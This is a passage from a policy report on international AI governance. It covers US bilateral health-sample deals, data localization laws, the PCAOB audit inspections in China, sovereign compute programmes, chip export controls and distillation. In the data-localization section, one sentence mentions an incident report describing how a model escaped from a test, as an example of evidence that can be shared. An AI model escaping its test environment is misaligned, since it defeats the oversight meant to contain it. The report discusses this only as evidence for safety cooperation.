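The United States announced its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025 and has not joined the annex negotiations. Instead, it has been seeking samples from individual countries as part of new health aid agreements. *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (Munga and Mosero, 2026) reports that 22 African countries signed such aid agreements within three months. Not all of them agreed to share samples. Public Citizen found that by July 2026 at least 11 countries, including Nigeria, Uganda, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, had signed separate specimen-sharing agreements.

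Under the US Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025), a country must begin sending samples and related data within five days of an American request. The US government may pass them to up to ten American companies or other organisations. If one of them develops a medicine mainly from a country's samples, that country is next in line for it after American domestic needs, if funds are available. The agreement lasts 25 years, while Health Policy Watch's *US-Africa Bilateral Deals Steam Ahead* notes that the aid agreements cover only five. A country that fails to share could lose its aid, and membership of a multilateral scheme does not excuse it from sharing.

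Some countries have obtained better terms. Public Citizen examined seven signed agreements and found that Nigeria, Mozambique and Uganda secured the right to know who receives their samples. Nigeria and Uganda will also get credit in publications. But a vaccine often combines material from several countries, so the United States could say it did not develop a product "primarily" from any one country's samples.

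Others refused altogether. Kenya said that it had not signed a specimen-sharing agreement (Devex, *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*). Zimbabwe rejected its aid deal in February 2026, partly because it would have had to supply samples with no assurance of getting the resulting medicines. In September the United States announced an end to all health aid to Zimbabwe (Zimba, 2026, *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal*). Zambia, by contrast, signed a deal worth $2.49 billion in October, including $1.52 billion from the United States, after the two governments removed the clauses on specimens and patient data (Zimba, 2026, *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact*). Zambia is a major copper producer, but its government said that the two countries would negotiate over minerals separately.

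These deals could get samples to American laboratories faster than a WHO system that does not yet exist, which may matter in the next outbreak. But they weaken the bloc negotiating the annex, because a manufacturer that Washington supplies with samples would not have to accept WHO's terms. Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) also raised the concern that the United States was using health aid to extract favourable terms on data and natural resources. Public Citizen suggests that African countries could limit the damage by sharing sequences through common databases instead of sending them only to Washington.

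### The AI equivalents of a sample and a vaccine

The closest AI equivalent of a pathogen sample is evidence of a dangerous system, and the equivalent of a vaccine is whatever protects people from that system.

| Disease | AI | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen sample | Records of an incident, or access to the model that caused it | The developer, and sometimes the victims or their government |
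| Genetic sequence | The prompt or method that triggers the dangerous behaviour | Anyone who has seen it |
| Vaccine | A safeguard, software fix or defensive tool | Mainly frontier developers |

Suppose attackers use an AI model to break into the computer systems of Kenyan hospitals. Kenya's government has records of the attack, which an American developer could use to build a tool that detects similar attacks. Under a scheme like the influenza framework, Kenya would send the records on standard terms, and the developer would provide the tool free or cheaply to Kenya and other countries at risk. This is narrower than the assured-access bargain, because the country would get protection from a specific danger rather than a general right to frontier models.

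Some of this would be easier than sharing vaccines, because giving one country a software fix doesn't leave less for the others. Tools that need a lot of compute to run would be more like vaccines. Developers could also pay a yearly contribution to the safety institutes whose evidence they use, as flu manufacturers do for WHO's network.

The main difficulty is that poorer countries would have less to bargain with than Indonesia did. A frontier developer often has both the evidence and the means to fix the problem, so it may need nothing from Kenya. If attackers use the same model in ten countries, the developer can also get the records from one of the other nine. Withholding records would barely affect the developer but would leave Kenya's neighbours less prepared. Countries would have more influence if they agreed on common terms in advance, although the American health deals suggest that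 a rich government could still persuade some of them to abandon those terms.

Under Love's proposal, governments would not need to control evidence to gain leverage. They could refuse to let a developer sell its model unless the developer reported serious incidents and provided fixes to every affected country. They would not have to claim that the incident records or the model belonged to the nation.

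## Data localization laws and cross-border work on risks

Many governments already restrict what companies and researchers may send abroad, mostly under laws that predate frontier AI. One of these laws could cover a safety institute's record of an AI incident, much as Brazilian researchers feared that a new law covered their Zika samples. The laws have been in force long enough to show what happens to joint work on disease, cyberattacks and corporate fraud when evidence has to stay in one country.

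### What the laws require

The mildest data localization laws only require companies to keep a copy of certain data in the country. *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023), a survey written for the OECD, reports that Swedish companies must keep their accounts in Sweden for seven years but may hold another copy anywhere. Since 2015 Russia has required companies to record Russians' personal data in a database in Russia before sending a copy abroad, and it blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not complying. Since 2023 companies have also had to notify the regulator of these transfers, which it can refuse.

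India's central bank has gone further, requiring companies since 2018 to store payment records only in India. They may process a payment abroad but must then delete the foreign copy within a day. When Mastercard broke this rule, the bank barred it from taking on new Indian customers for almost a year.

Other laws allow data to be sent abroad under certain conditions. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, personal data can go freely to countries whose data protection the European Commission considers adequate. Anyone sending data elsewhere usually needs a contract that binds the recipient to European standards.

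China requires a security assessment before a company sends large volumes of personal data, or any "important data", abroad. Data counts as important if it could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. The company assesses the risks itself and applies to the provincial regulator, and the national regulator then has 45 days to decide. China relaxed some of these rules in 2024, so companies need not treat data as important unless officials have identified it as such. The rules for human genetic data are stricter. Foreign organisations need a Chinese partner to study it, and the government reviews any transfer of genome sequences from more than 500 people.

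The United States restricts data transfers to only six countries. The Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024) names China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. According to JD Supra's *New DOJ rule limits cross-border data transfers to protect national security*, the rule has barred Americans since 8 April 2025 from selling these countries sensitive data in bulk or giving them access to bulk genetic data. Genomes from as few as 100 people can count as bulk data, while health records must cover more than 10,000 people.

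### How many laws there are

Del Giovane and colleagues found 96 data localization measures in force in 40 countries in early 2023, about half of them introduced since 2015. The published version of the study, the OECD's *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, counts 100, apparently by adding four drafts. No newer count has replaced it, and the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, was still citing it in March 2026 (DCO, 2026).

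More than two-thirds of the data localization measures required local storage and banned sending the data abroad. Such bans made up 91% of measures outside the OECD and 35% of those inside it.

However, the study counted only laws that explicitly require companies to store or process data at home, so it left out the GDPR's transfer rules. It also predates the American rule. These two sets of rules have the best-documented effects on research, so the number of measures the study counted is a poor guide to how much such measures obstruct cooperation.

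### Which laws claim the data for the nation

Governments say they keep data at home to protect privacy, give police and regulators access, keep it from hostile states, and build up domestic industry. Del Giovane and colleagues warn that the stated reason may not be the real one. For instance, a government can cite cybersecurity when it mainly wants to help local companies.

| Law | Main stated purpose | National claim to the data? |
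|---|---|---|
| Russia's personal data law | Protecting citizens' data, though it also helps the security services | No |
| India's payment data rule | Supervising payments | No |
| EU transfer rules | Privacy | No, the rights belong to individuals |
| China's data security law | National security, sovereignty and development | Partly |
| China's human genetic data rules | Biosecurity and control of a national resource | Yes |
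| US bulk data rule | National security | No |

The clearest claim is in China's 2021 biosecurity law, which declares that the state has sovereignty over the country's human genetic resources. India's draft e-commerce policy made a similar claim about data in general, but India's 2023 data protection law did not adopt it and allows transfers to any country the government has not restricted.

The World Economic Forum's *AI geopolitics and data centres in the age of technological rivalry* (2025) describes data as a strategic asset and groups the EU with China as governments that keep sensitive data within their borders. But a European hospital can often send records abroad if the recipient agrees to protect them, whereas China can block a transfer because of what the data might mean for the nation. The US rule is meant partly to stop hostile states from using AI to combine data sets and find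 Americans to spy on or blackmail, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Final Rule Addressing Threat Posed by Foreign Adversaries’ Access*. A government can have this security concern without regarding medical records as its property.

### Health research between Europe and America

The GDPR shows how much a privacy law can disrupt cooperation between allies. The US National Institutes of Health had about 5,000 joint projects with countries in the European Economic Area, and the GDPR's rules on data transfers suspended or delayed at least 40 studies of cancer risks, according to NSHG-PM, a Nordic society for human genetics. The Royal Irish Academy's *European academy networks call for urgent solution to health data transfer barriers* estimates that more than 5,000 projects were affected in 2019.

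"Affected" can mean anything from extra paperwork to cancellation, so the larger number is a poor measure of how much research was lost. The individual cases are more informative. Science|Business' *Data protections rules ‘harming EU leadership’ in health research, says report* describes a Danish government laboratory that had to recall samples from American-led projects, and European and American Alzheimer's researchers who could not pool personal data. Both cases come from ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM's *International Sharing of Personal Health Data for Research* (2021), a report by three networks of European academies that wanted the rules changed.

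Part of the problem was that NIH, a US government agency, could not sign contracts that would subject it to European courts. Consent was rarely an alternative, because a biobank often has no contact with the people whose data it holds, as *Disruptive and avoidable* points out. In 2023 the EU made it easier to transfer data to American companies that join a certification scheme, but federal agencies cannot join.

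Uncertainty about the law made things worse. Helsinki and Kuopio are both in Finland and subject to the same EU law, but Francis Collins, then director of NIH, said that nothing was happening in his collaborations in Helsinki, while others in Kuopio were moving ahead because the lawyers there thought they could find a solution (Times Higher Education, *US researchers see EU privacy rules as brake on collaboration*).

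The rules may also have encouraged better methods. Participants in the interview study *Enablers and barriers to the secondary use of health data in Europe* said the GDPR slowed projects but prompted researchers to analyse data without sharing whole data sets.

### Closing American databases to six countries

The American restrictions were more abrupt. On 4 April 2025, four days before the Justice Department's rule took effect, NIH barred institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access databases (NIH's *Implementation Update*, 2025). The ban covered 21 databases with information on genetic variation, cancer and neurodegenerative disease (University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other 'countries of concern' barred*, 2025). One was a cancer statistics database that scientists in China used heavily. NIH also said it was ending existing projects that used the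 data (Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*).

NIH's restrictions went further than the Justice Department's rule required. The final rule had widened the exemptions for research, as Hogan Lovells' *DOJ restricts data transfers to protect national security* explains. In September 2025 NIH added limits on sharing human tissue and other samples, which also went beyond the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *NIH Adopts Bulk Sensitive Data Policy Beyond DOJ Rule Requirements* (2025).

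Yicai's *US access ban to biomedical data to hinder innovative intl cooperation projects* reported, in the week the ban began, that researchers in China expected it to harm important joint projects. That was a forecast, and there is no good count of the projects that ended. Still, the ban fits the view that rivalry matters more than resource claims, because Washington cut off its rivals but not its allies, citing what those rivals might do with the data.

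### Sharing information about cyberattacks

Cybersecurity companies protect customers in one country partly by studying attacks in another. If a company protects banks in both Brazil and Germany, it can take the internet address behind an attack from a Brazilian bank's logs and block it for the German banks. A law that keeps those logs in Brazil could delay or prevent this.

Del Giovane and colleagues conclude that localization can increase cybersecurity risks in this way. This is plausible, but they do not measure how many warnings failed to get through, and the size of the danger is unknown. Their evidence comes from businesses they consulted, including cloud providers that would save money if governments dropped the laws. Logs with personal data removed may also be enough to block an attack.

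China claims information about risks more directly through its rules on software flaws. Since September 2021, companies that make or supply software in China have had to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. Nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. That November, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found Log4Shell, a flaw in free software used by millions of computers, and told the American foundation that maintains the software. The industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry as well.

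The foundation got its warning, and programmers around the world could fix the flaw. But Chinese companies learned to tell their own government quickly. The Chinese government could then use a flaw to attack others before the software's maker has fixed it. Requiring AI incident reports to go to a security agency first would create the same danger.

### How American inspectors got Chinese audit papers

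The dispute over company audits is the best evidence that a state can keep its claim to data and still let a rival examine it. Chinese companies that sell shares in New York publish accounts checked by an auditor. A US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects such auditors in more than 50 jurisdictions by reading their working papers. China refused to allow these inspections for more than a decade.

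Rules that China issued in 2009 required either that its own regulators lead any inspection on its territory or that the foreign regulator rely on their results. In 2012 the United States brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of five large accounting firms (Sassi, Hung and Leung, 2022, *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement on inspection*). A 2013 agreement provided for exchanging some information but did not settle the question of inspections. The two sides tried a pilot inspection of one firm in 2016, but it failed because China withheld some papers and blacked out parts of others, citing state secrets, according to *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities* (Lee, 2022).

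Congress then passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, under which a company would lose its place on American markets if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. By early November 2022, US authorities had named 165 Chinese companies as at risk of removal.

In August 2022 China agreed to inspections. The two governments never published the agreement, only their own summaries of it (Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*). More than 30 American staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, examining eight audits by two firms and reading thousands of pages. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) reports that China gave the inspectors everything they asked for, with nothing removed. The East is Read's *Beijing is happy about China-U.S. audit oversight cooperation, too* translates the Chinese regulator's account, which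 emphasizes the regulator's own role.

| Issue | What gave the Americans access | What China kept |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the audits | The PCAOB chose alone, and included large state-owned companies | Notice of the choice, so that it could arrange the inspection |
| Papers | Inspectors saw complete papers and could keep what they needed | Papers passed through the Chinese regulator, and inspectors could only view certain restricted data in a controlled setting |
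| Interviews | Inspectors could question anyone who worked on the audit | Chinese officials took part |
| Personal data | Inspectors could see it where they needed it | Separate handling to comply with Chinese law |
| Place | Inspectors worked on site | The site was in Hong Kong, on Chinese territory |

American control over the choice of audits probably mattered most. If a regulator has falsified 100 of its 1,000 records and inspectors pick 20 at random, they have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one false record. That chance can fall to zero if the regulator picks the 20. China's right to attend interviews may have made some witnesses more careful, but it hampered American inspectors much less than a Chinese right to choose the files would have.

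China also became more flexible about what counted as secret. Officials had blacked out audit papers on the grounds that they contained state secrets or vast amounts of user data, but six years later China's regulator said that such papers generally contain neither. China kept its laws against sending data abroad but decided that this use of the data could comply with them.

PCAOB inspectors found serious faults in seven of the eight audits, and the board published the results in May 2023. In November 2023 it fined three firms and four people in China a total of $7.9 million (PCAOB, *All International Updates*). In 2025 it permanently barred a Hong Kong auditor over work for companies including Luckin Coffee (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*, 2025).

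This cooperation took place despite the rivalry between the United States and China. The inspectors kept working in Hong Kong after Washington introduced its controls on advanced chips in October 2022. But the bargain depended on a specific threat that China wanted to avoid. The most sensitive companies could also avoid inspection by delisting, and five large state-owned companies announced two weeks before the agreement that they would leave the New York exchange.

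Access has needed constant attention since then. In February 2026 the head of the US securities regulator said that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the deal (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In October the PCAOB's chairman watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that this was the first visit to mainland China by a head of the board, and that the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards there.

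A similar bargain over AI would need a similar threat, such as closing a large market to developers that refuse inspection. That would worry a company that sells access to its model, but it would matter much less to one that publishes its model weights, because people in that market could still download them.

### What AI cooperation would need to move

Most data localization laws protect information about people. Much of the evidence about AI risks is about AI systems instead, so the laws restrict it much less than evidence that includes personal data.

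| Evidence | What it may contain | Which laws could restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | What the system did, and sometimes the names of victims or users | EU rules if the report identifies people; Chinese rules if officials consider it important data |
| Test results | Scores, methods and descriptions of failures | Usually none, except China's rules on important data |
| Usage logs | Users' conversations with a model, including health and financial details | EU, Russian and Chinese rules; the US rule for bulk sensitive data going to the six countries |
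| Dangerous test questions | Technical details about weapons or cyberattacks | Rarely localization laws, but often secrecy laws and export controls |

Usage logs can show that someone is using a model to plan an attack, but they are the hardest to share. Removing names is not enough to make them anonymous, because people reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. Under the Justice Department's rule, an American developer could send logs to British testers, but it could face criminal penalties for sending the same logs to a Chinese institute if they included health details of more than 10,000 Americans.

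Incident reports should be easier to share, because a developer can describe how a model escaped from a test without naming anyone, and EU transfer rules do not cover such a description. In China the same report could count as important data, since it concerns national security, and a 45-day assessment would make it too late to serve as a warning. The planned incident line between Washington and Beijing could avoid this problem if the governments sent the alerts, because the laws mainly bind companies and researchers. A government would still need to get the information from its developers quickly.

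Privacy law gives a government little reason to withhold test results or a description of a dangerous method. If a government does withhold them, the reason is probably security, commercial secrecy or distrust.

### Testing without moving the data

The simplest way around localization laws is to share only results. Each country's safety institute runs the same test on its own data and publishes the score. This requires little trust as long as nobody has a reason to cheat. If a government might hide bad results, other countries would want to check a sample of records they choose themselves, as in the audits, but they could not sample an incident that the government had left off the list of records.

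A more ambitious method is to send the test to the data. A foreign institute writes a program, and the host runs it on records that never leave the country and sends back only the totals. Suppose a model gave dangerous help in 12 of 4,000 conversations in one country and 30 of 6,000 in another. The two institutes can exchange those four numbers and calculate a combined rate of 42 in 10,000, or 0.42%.

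Totals can miss some attacks, though. Suppose that institutes in two countries each investigate anyone who makes eight suspicious requests, and that an attacker makes five in each country under different names. Neither institute would notice unless they could compare individual records and see that the same person had made all ten. Health researchers have met a milder form of this problem. Science|Business reports that changing one study to comply with the GDPR risked higher costs, a smaller sample and less accurate results.

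Letting foreign experts log in from abroad does not avoid the laws either. China treats remote access as a transfer, and the Royal Irish Academy notes that the EU's rules also affect outside researchers who want to use data at its original location. Experts may therefore have to travel to a secure room to read the material, as the inspectors did in Hong Kong. That work took thirty people nine weeks, or 270 person-weeks, for eight audits and some related investigations. A safety institute with a small staff could do this for a serious incident but not for every new model.

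Secure rooms also protect large datasets better than short secrets. A visitor who reads thousands of user records will forget nearly all of them, but may easily remember a short prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon. Sending the test to the data instead puts the tester's secrets at risk, because the host could copy the test questions and train its model on them.

Special chips can run a program in a sealed area that neither the host nor the visitor can read. This would protect both the host's data and the visitor's questions, and foreign institutes could also use it to test models. But the host still has the machine, and researchers with access to the hardware have repeatedly broken into such areas.

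## Sovereign AI programmes and control of compute

Governments want data centres in their own countries partly because hosting the hardware gives them an advantage. But a data centre can be in one country, belong to a company from a second and depend on chips that a third can withhold, so the host does not necessarily have the most control over it.

### Location, ownership and chip supply

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), ask how much compute is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips. They counted the data centres of nine leading cloud providers, which together have about 70% of the world market. They found AI chips, mostly from Nvidia, at 132 sites in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The only sites in South America were in Brazil, and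 the only ones in Africa were in South Africa. If sovereign compute must be domestically owned as well as on a country's territory, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have it, although the count left out smaller local providers.

| What a state has | What it can do | Who can still get in its way |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre on its soil | Inspect it, or cut off its power | The operator's home government, by ordering the company to hand over data or stop the service |
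| A domestic operator | Require records of who trains what, and stop a customer | The chip supplier's government, by refusing new chips |
| Domestic chip design and production | Expand without asking a foreign chip company | Foreign makers of chipmaking machines and materials |
| Spare electricity | Decide how much compute anyone can build there | Chip suppliers |
| A model and its weights | Run, change and test the model without permission | Whoever controls the chips the model runs on |

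*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that regions short of grid capacity, water or network connections will struggle to run AI, however good their software is. The need for electricity is easy to overlook because it is not specific to AI.

The country where a data centre is located and the country where its owner is based can make conflicting claims over it, because international law lets a state regulate both what happens on its territory and what its companies do abroad. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows US authorities to demand data from American companies wherever they store it, and Chatham House reports growing concern about this even among US allies. China has similar laws.

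*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. The researchers could not identify an operator for another 36% of the value, so American companies accounted for about 75% (48/64) of the value with a known operator. These figures are rough because they come from public reports up to late 2024 and many Chinese projects are secret.

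American cloud companies now sell products designed to reassure foreign governments. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, which stops the company from reading their data but not from switching off the service. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to go to court to fight any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, interpret such promises as an admission that customers who buy these products are still exposed to American law.

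### What national strategies leave out

Governments' published plans cover only part of what AI depends on. In *AI supply chain country report*, Cambridge researchers Liu and Turobov (November 2026) compared 117 policy documents with a list of 137 things needed to build and run AI, from helium to data centre capacity. The documents came from most of 47 countries and territories, the EU and the OECD.

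About a third of all mentions concerned four of the 137 items: public funding, standards bodies, rules on where data is hosted, and national datasets. About 46 items, a third of the total, did not appear in any document. Governments tended to name the familiar parts of AI, such as language models, and overlook the materials, chip packaging and networking equipment that these depend on.

Liu and Turobov also recorded which items each country's companies supply and which are made on its territory. Swiss-based companies supply nine items, but only one is produced in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, but four are produced in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. Switzerland can regulate its companies but cannot inspect their foreign factories without permission. Vietnam can inspect the factories on its soil, but their foreign owners could move production elsewhere. Liu and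 Turobov caution that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government has control.

This challenges the view that national control helps states bargain, because a government is unlikely to bargain well with a strength missing from its strategy. But officials may know about a strength without including it in a published strategy. The count also treats every item as equally important, so a country with a near-monopoly on one essential item could look weaker than a country with small shares of several.

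### Four national programmes

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks 185 government-backed projects. Of these, 59% are for infrastructure, 32% for models and 9% for data. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, although the totals mix announced investment with money already spent. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of the infrastructure and model projects have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

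**The European Union** is trying to control who runs its data centres. The European Commission's technological sovereignty package of June 2026 includes the Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to keep foreign providers from running the most sensitive work. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the act has four tiers, with requirements for European ownership and location that depend on how sensitive the infrastructure is. An earlier initiative, announced in February 2025, seeks to raise €200 billion for AI, mostly from private investors. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* lists it among efforts to catch up with the countries that dominate compute.

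**The United Kingdom** has a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*. The government's January 2025 AI action plan accepts a mix of public compute, private compute in Britain and compute in partner countries. Chatham House considers a fully homegrown system unrealistic for Britain. In October 2026 the government's science advisers warned that without urgent action the country risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" (Daws 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). *Locked in*, by the British think tank IPPR, gives American restrictions on access to models as one reason for urgency.

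**The UAE** has money and cheap electricity, and has committed $200 billion to AI infrastructure. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States on plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*. Abu Dhabi also has a $3.54 billion "sovereign" cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. Sensitive government data stays in the emirate, but the American company Oracle operates the cloud.

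**India** has focused more on public services, including healthcare, farming and AI in its many languages. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore ($1.25 billion) over five years, part of which subsidises computing time for researchers and companies. *Sovereign AI* (2025) notes that India still depends on others for chip design and cloud infrastructure. India also lacks a coordinated way to govern how models are updated and how they behave after release.

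None of the four programmes would end dependence on American technology soon. CNAS concludes that building a national data centre to avoid American cloud companies only moves the dependence to another layer, usually the chips. Brookings (2026) therefore recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government works out what it depends on at each layer and finds alternative suppliers and partners where it can.

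### American controls on chips

The United States has the most power to withhold compute. It restricted China's access to chipmaking equipment as early as 2019 and to advanced AI chips in 2022, then tightened the rules in each of the next three years. The Biden administration's caps on sales to most other countries lasted only from January to May 2025, when the Trump administration dropped them and made deals with Gulf states instead.

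Egan supports both restricting rivals and supplying partners. She argues that broad restrictions push even allies to look for chips elsewhere, and that smuggling weakens the controls on China. The controls can also affect countries they do not target. Meinhardt and colleagues describe, for example, how Kazakhstan waited a long time for the Nvidia chips in its first supercomputer.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. This condition resembled an oil royalty more than a security measure, since taking a share of the revenue does not reduce any danger the chip poses. It is perhaps the clearest case of the US government treating compute as a national resource and claiming first right to the benefits.

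Chinese developers could also use chips they were not allowed to import by renting them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, would expect a year or more between major releases, twice the present gap, if it lost this access entirely.

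Restricting Chinese access to foreign data centres could reduce or increase AI risks. Slower Chinese development would give governments more time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. But a data centre in Malaysia or Norway can keep records of what a Chinese customer trains there, and a foreign inspector might one day see them. If the customer moves to Chinese chips in China, outsiders will know less about its work.

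### The dispute over distillation

Controls on chips do not stop a developer from learning from a rival's model. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers, which takes a fraction of the compute needed to reach the same ability independently. Egan reports that many people believe the Chinese company DeepSeek used OpenAI's know-how for its R1 model, released about four months after OpenAI's comparable o1. She says DeepSeek might have obtained it through distillation or through conversations at Silicon Valley parties.

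On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended it in July as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

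Companies normally pursue breaches of contract themselves. When security agencies make the accusation, they treat the answers of a private company's model as a national loss. Critics of ownership claims would see this as security officials taking up a commercial dispute. However, the American companies would have objected to the copying however their government described it, and the agencies were accusing a rival, so the effect of treating models as national resources cannot be distinguished from the effect of rivalry in this case.

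The most likely harm to cooperation is indirect. A developer can prevent distillation by limiting how many questions a customer asks or by hiding the model's reasoning, but both measures make it harder for outside researchers to test the model unless the developer gives them special access. Some restrictions still make sense regardless of which country one wants to lead, because a company that distils a model may copy its dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

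### China's restrictions

China withholds resources too, including some that chipmakers need. Since August 2023 it has required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as the two countries eased their trade dispute.

China also controls exports of software. In August 2020 it added algorithms that recommend content to its list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave the government a say in any sale of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. This is a close precedent for a state claiming control over an AI model developed by a private company. But many leading Chinese developers have published their model weights, so Chinese policy has not consistently treated models as something to keep within the country.

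China has discouraged some imports as well. In September 2025, regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. China evidently accepts less compute now in return for less dependence on foreign chips later. Egan reports that a state fund is putting close to $100 billion into the country's chip industry.

### Dependence and shared dangers

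A memo by the Carnegie Endowment and Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance finds that many emerging and mid-sized economies seeking AI sovereignty worry mainly about depending on foreign suppliers, losing the value of their data and resources to foreign companies, and becoming subordinate to a great power. They tend to regard cross-border cyberattacks, biological weapons and rogue AI agents as remote risks. After the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, reaction abroad focused mainly on the American "kill switch", although the case had also drawn attention to what the models could do.

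The memo suggests that as dangerous capabilities spread, governments might come to see shared safety as a national interest. This could happen if widely available models caused failures in power grids or hospitals in several countries.

The memo's evidence is informed opinion, drawn from continuing research at the two institutions and a single workshop with experts from civil society, industry and universities. The workshop took place on 17 June 2026, days after the American order, so participants were almost certainly thinking about dependence. The memo does not count how often governments mention shared dangers, and its main purpose is to advise on American strategy.

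Chatham House's review of national strategies provides some independent support. It identifies six motives for sovereign AI: national security, economic growth, better public services, geopolitical advantage, national values and, for the United States and China, dominating frontier AI. Reducing dangers that countries share is not among them. Researchers could test the claim properly by recording how many of the 117 documents in the Cambridge study mention a cross-border AI danger and what each proposes to do about it.

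Still, a government would probably set out its plans for managing disasters somewhere other than in a strategy for buying chips. Britain, for example, has both a sovereign AI plan and one of the most active AI safety institutes.

### More developers to bring into an agreement

Sovereign AI programmes would make agreements on frontier AI harder if they produced many new frontier developers. So far, most are some way from doing so. South Korea's A.X K1, which a group led by SK Telecom trained from scratch in a government programme, is among the more ambitious. CNAS reports that it uses 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters at a time and learned from about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the active parameters times the tokens:

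6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

SK Telecom trained A.X K1 with about a fifth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. An agreement that covered only the largest training runs could leave such a model out. But South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025, and its models will grow. SK Telecom has also published A.X K1's weights, and if it did the same with a dangerous successor, the South Korean government could not keep a promise to restrict that model.

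Several governments are also duplicating effort by paying to train similar models, and the same money could fund a good deal of safety testing. Some duplication is useful because a flaw in one model may not affect another. But this benefit is smaller when programmes build on the same model, and 14 of the 25 model projects that disclose their base model used Meta's Llama.

Programmes that reduce dependence on another country may also provoke that country. The Stanford memo warns that the United States could see an independent group of countries with its own AI systems as a challenge to American security, and offer individual members deals to break the group up. Governments would then be bargaining over access when they could be working on common safety rules.

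### More states with expertise and a stake

A government that has trained a model or run a large data centre can better judge a developer's claims about safety. Its engineers know what records a training run produces and which ones a company could easily hand over. The government also has more reason to care about incidents, because its own hospitals or ministries may be using the model that fails.

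This could especially help mid-sized countries. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that more of them now see a need to cooperate. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) describes a "third path" for them between submission and self-sufficiency, in which small coalitions accept each other's different safety rules if the results are equivalent. Such coalitions would need members who can check this equivalence.

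Building AI does not automatically produce this expertise, though, as India's difficulty in governing models after release suggests. For countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can also matter more than controlling it, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A programme is more likely to help with cooperation on risks if it pays for testers as well as chips, and lets the testers share their findings.

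### Using chips to check compliance

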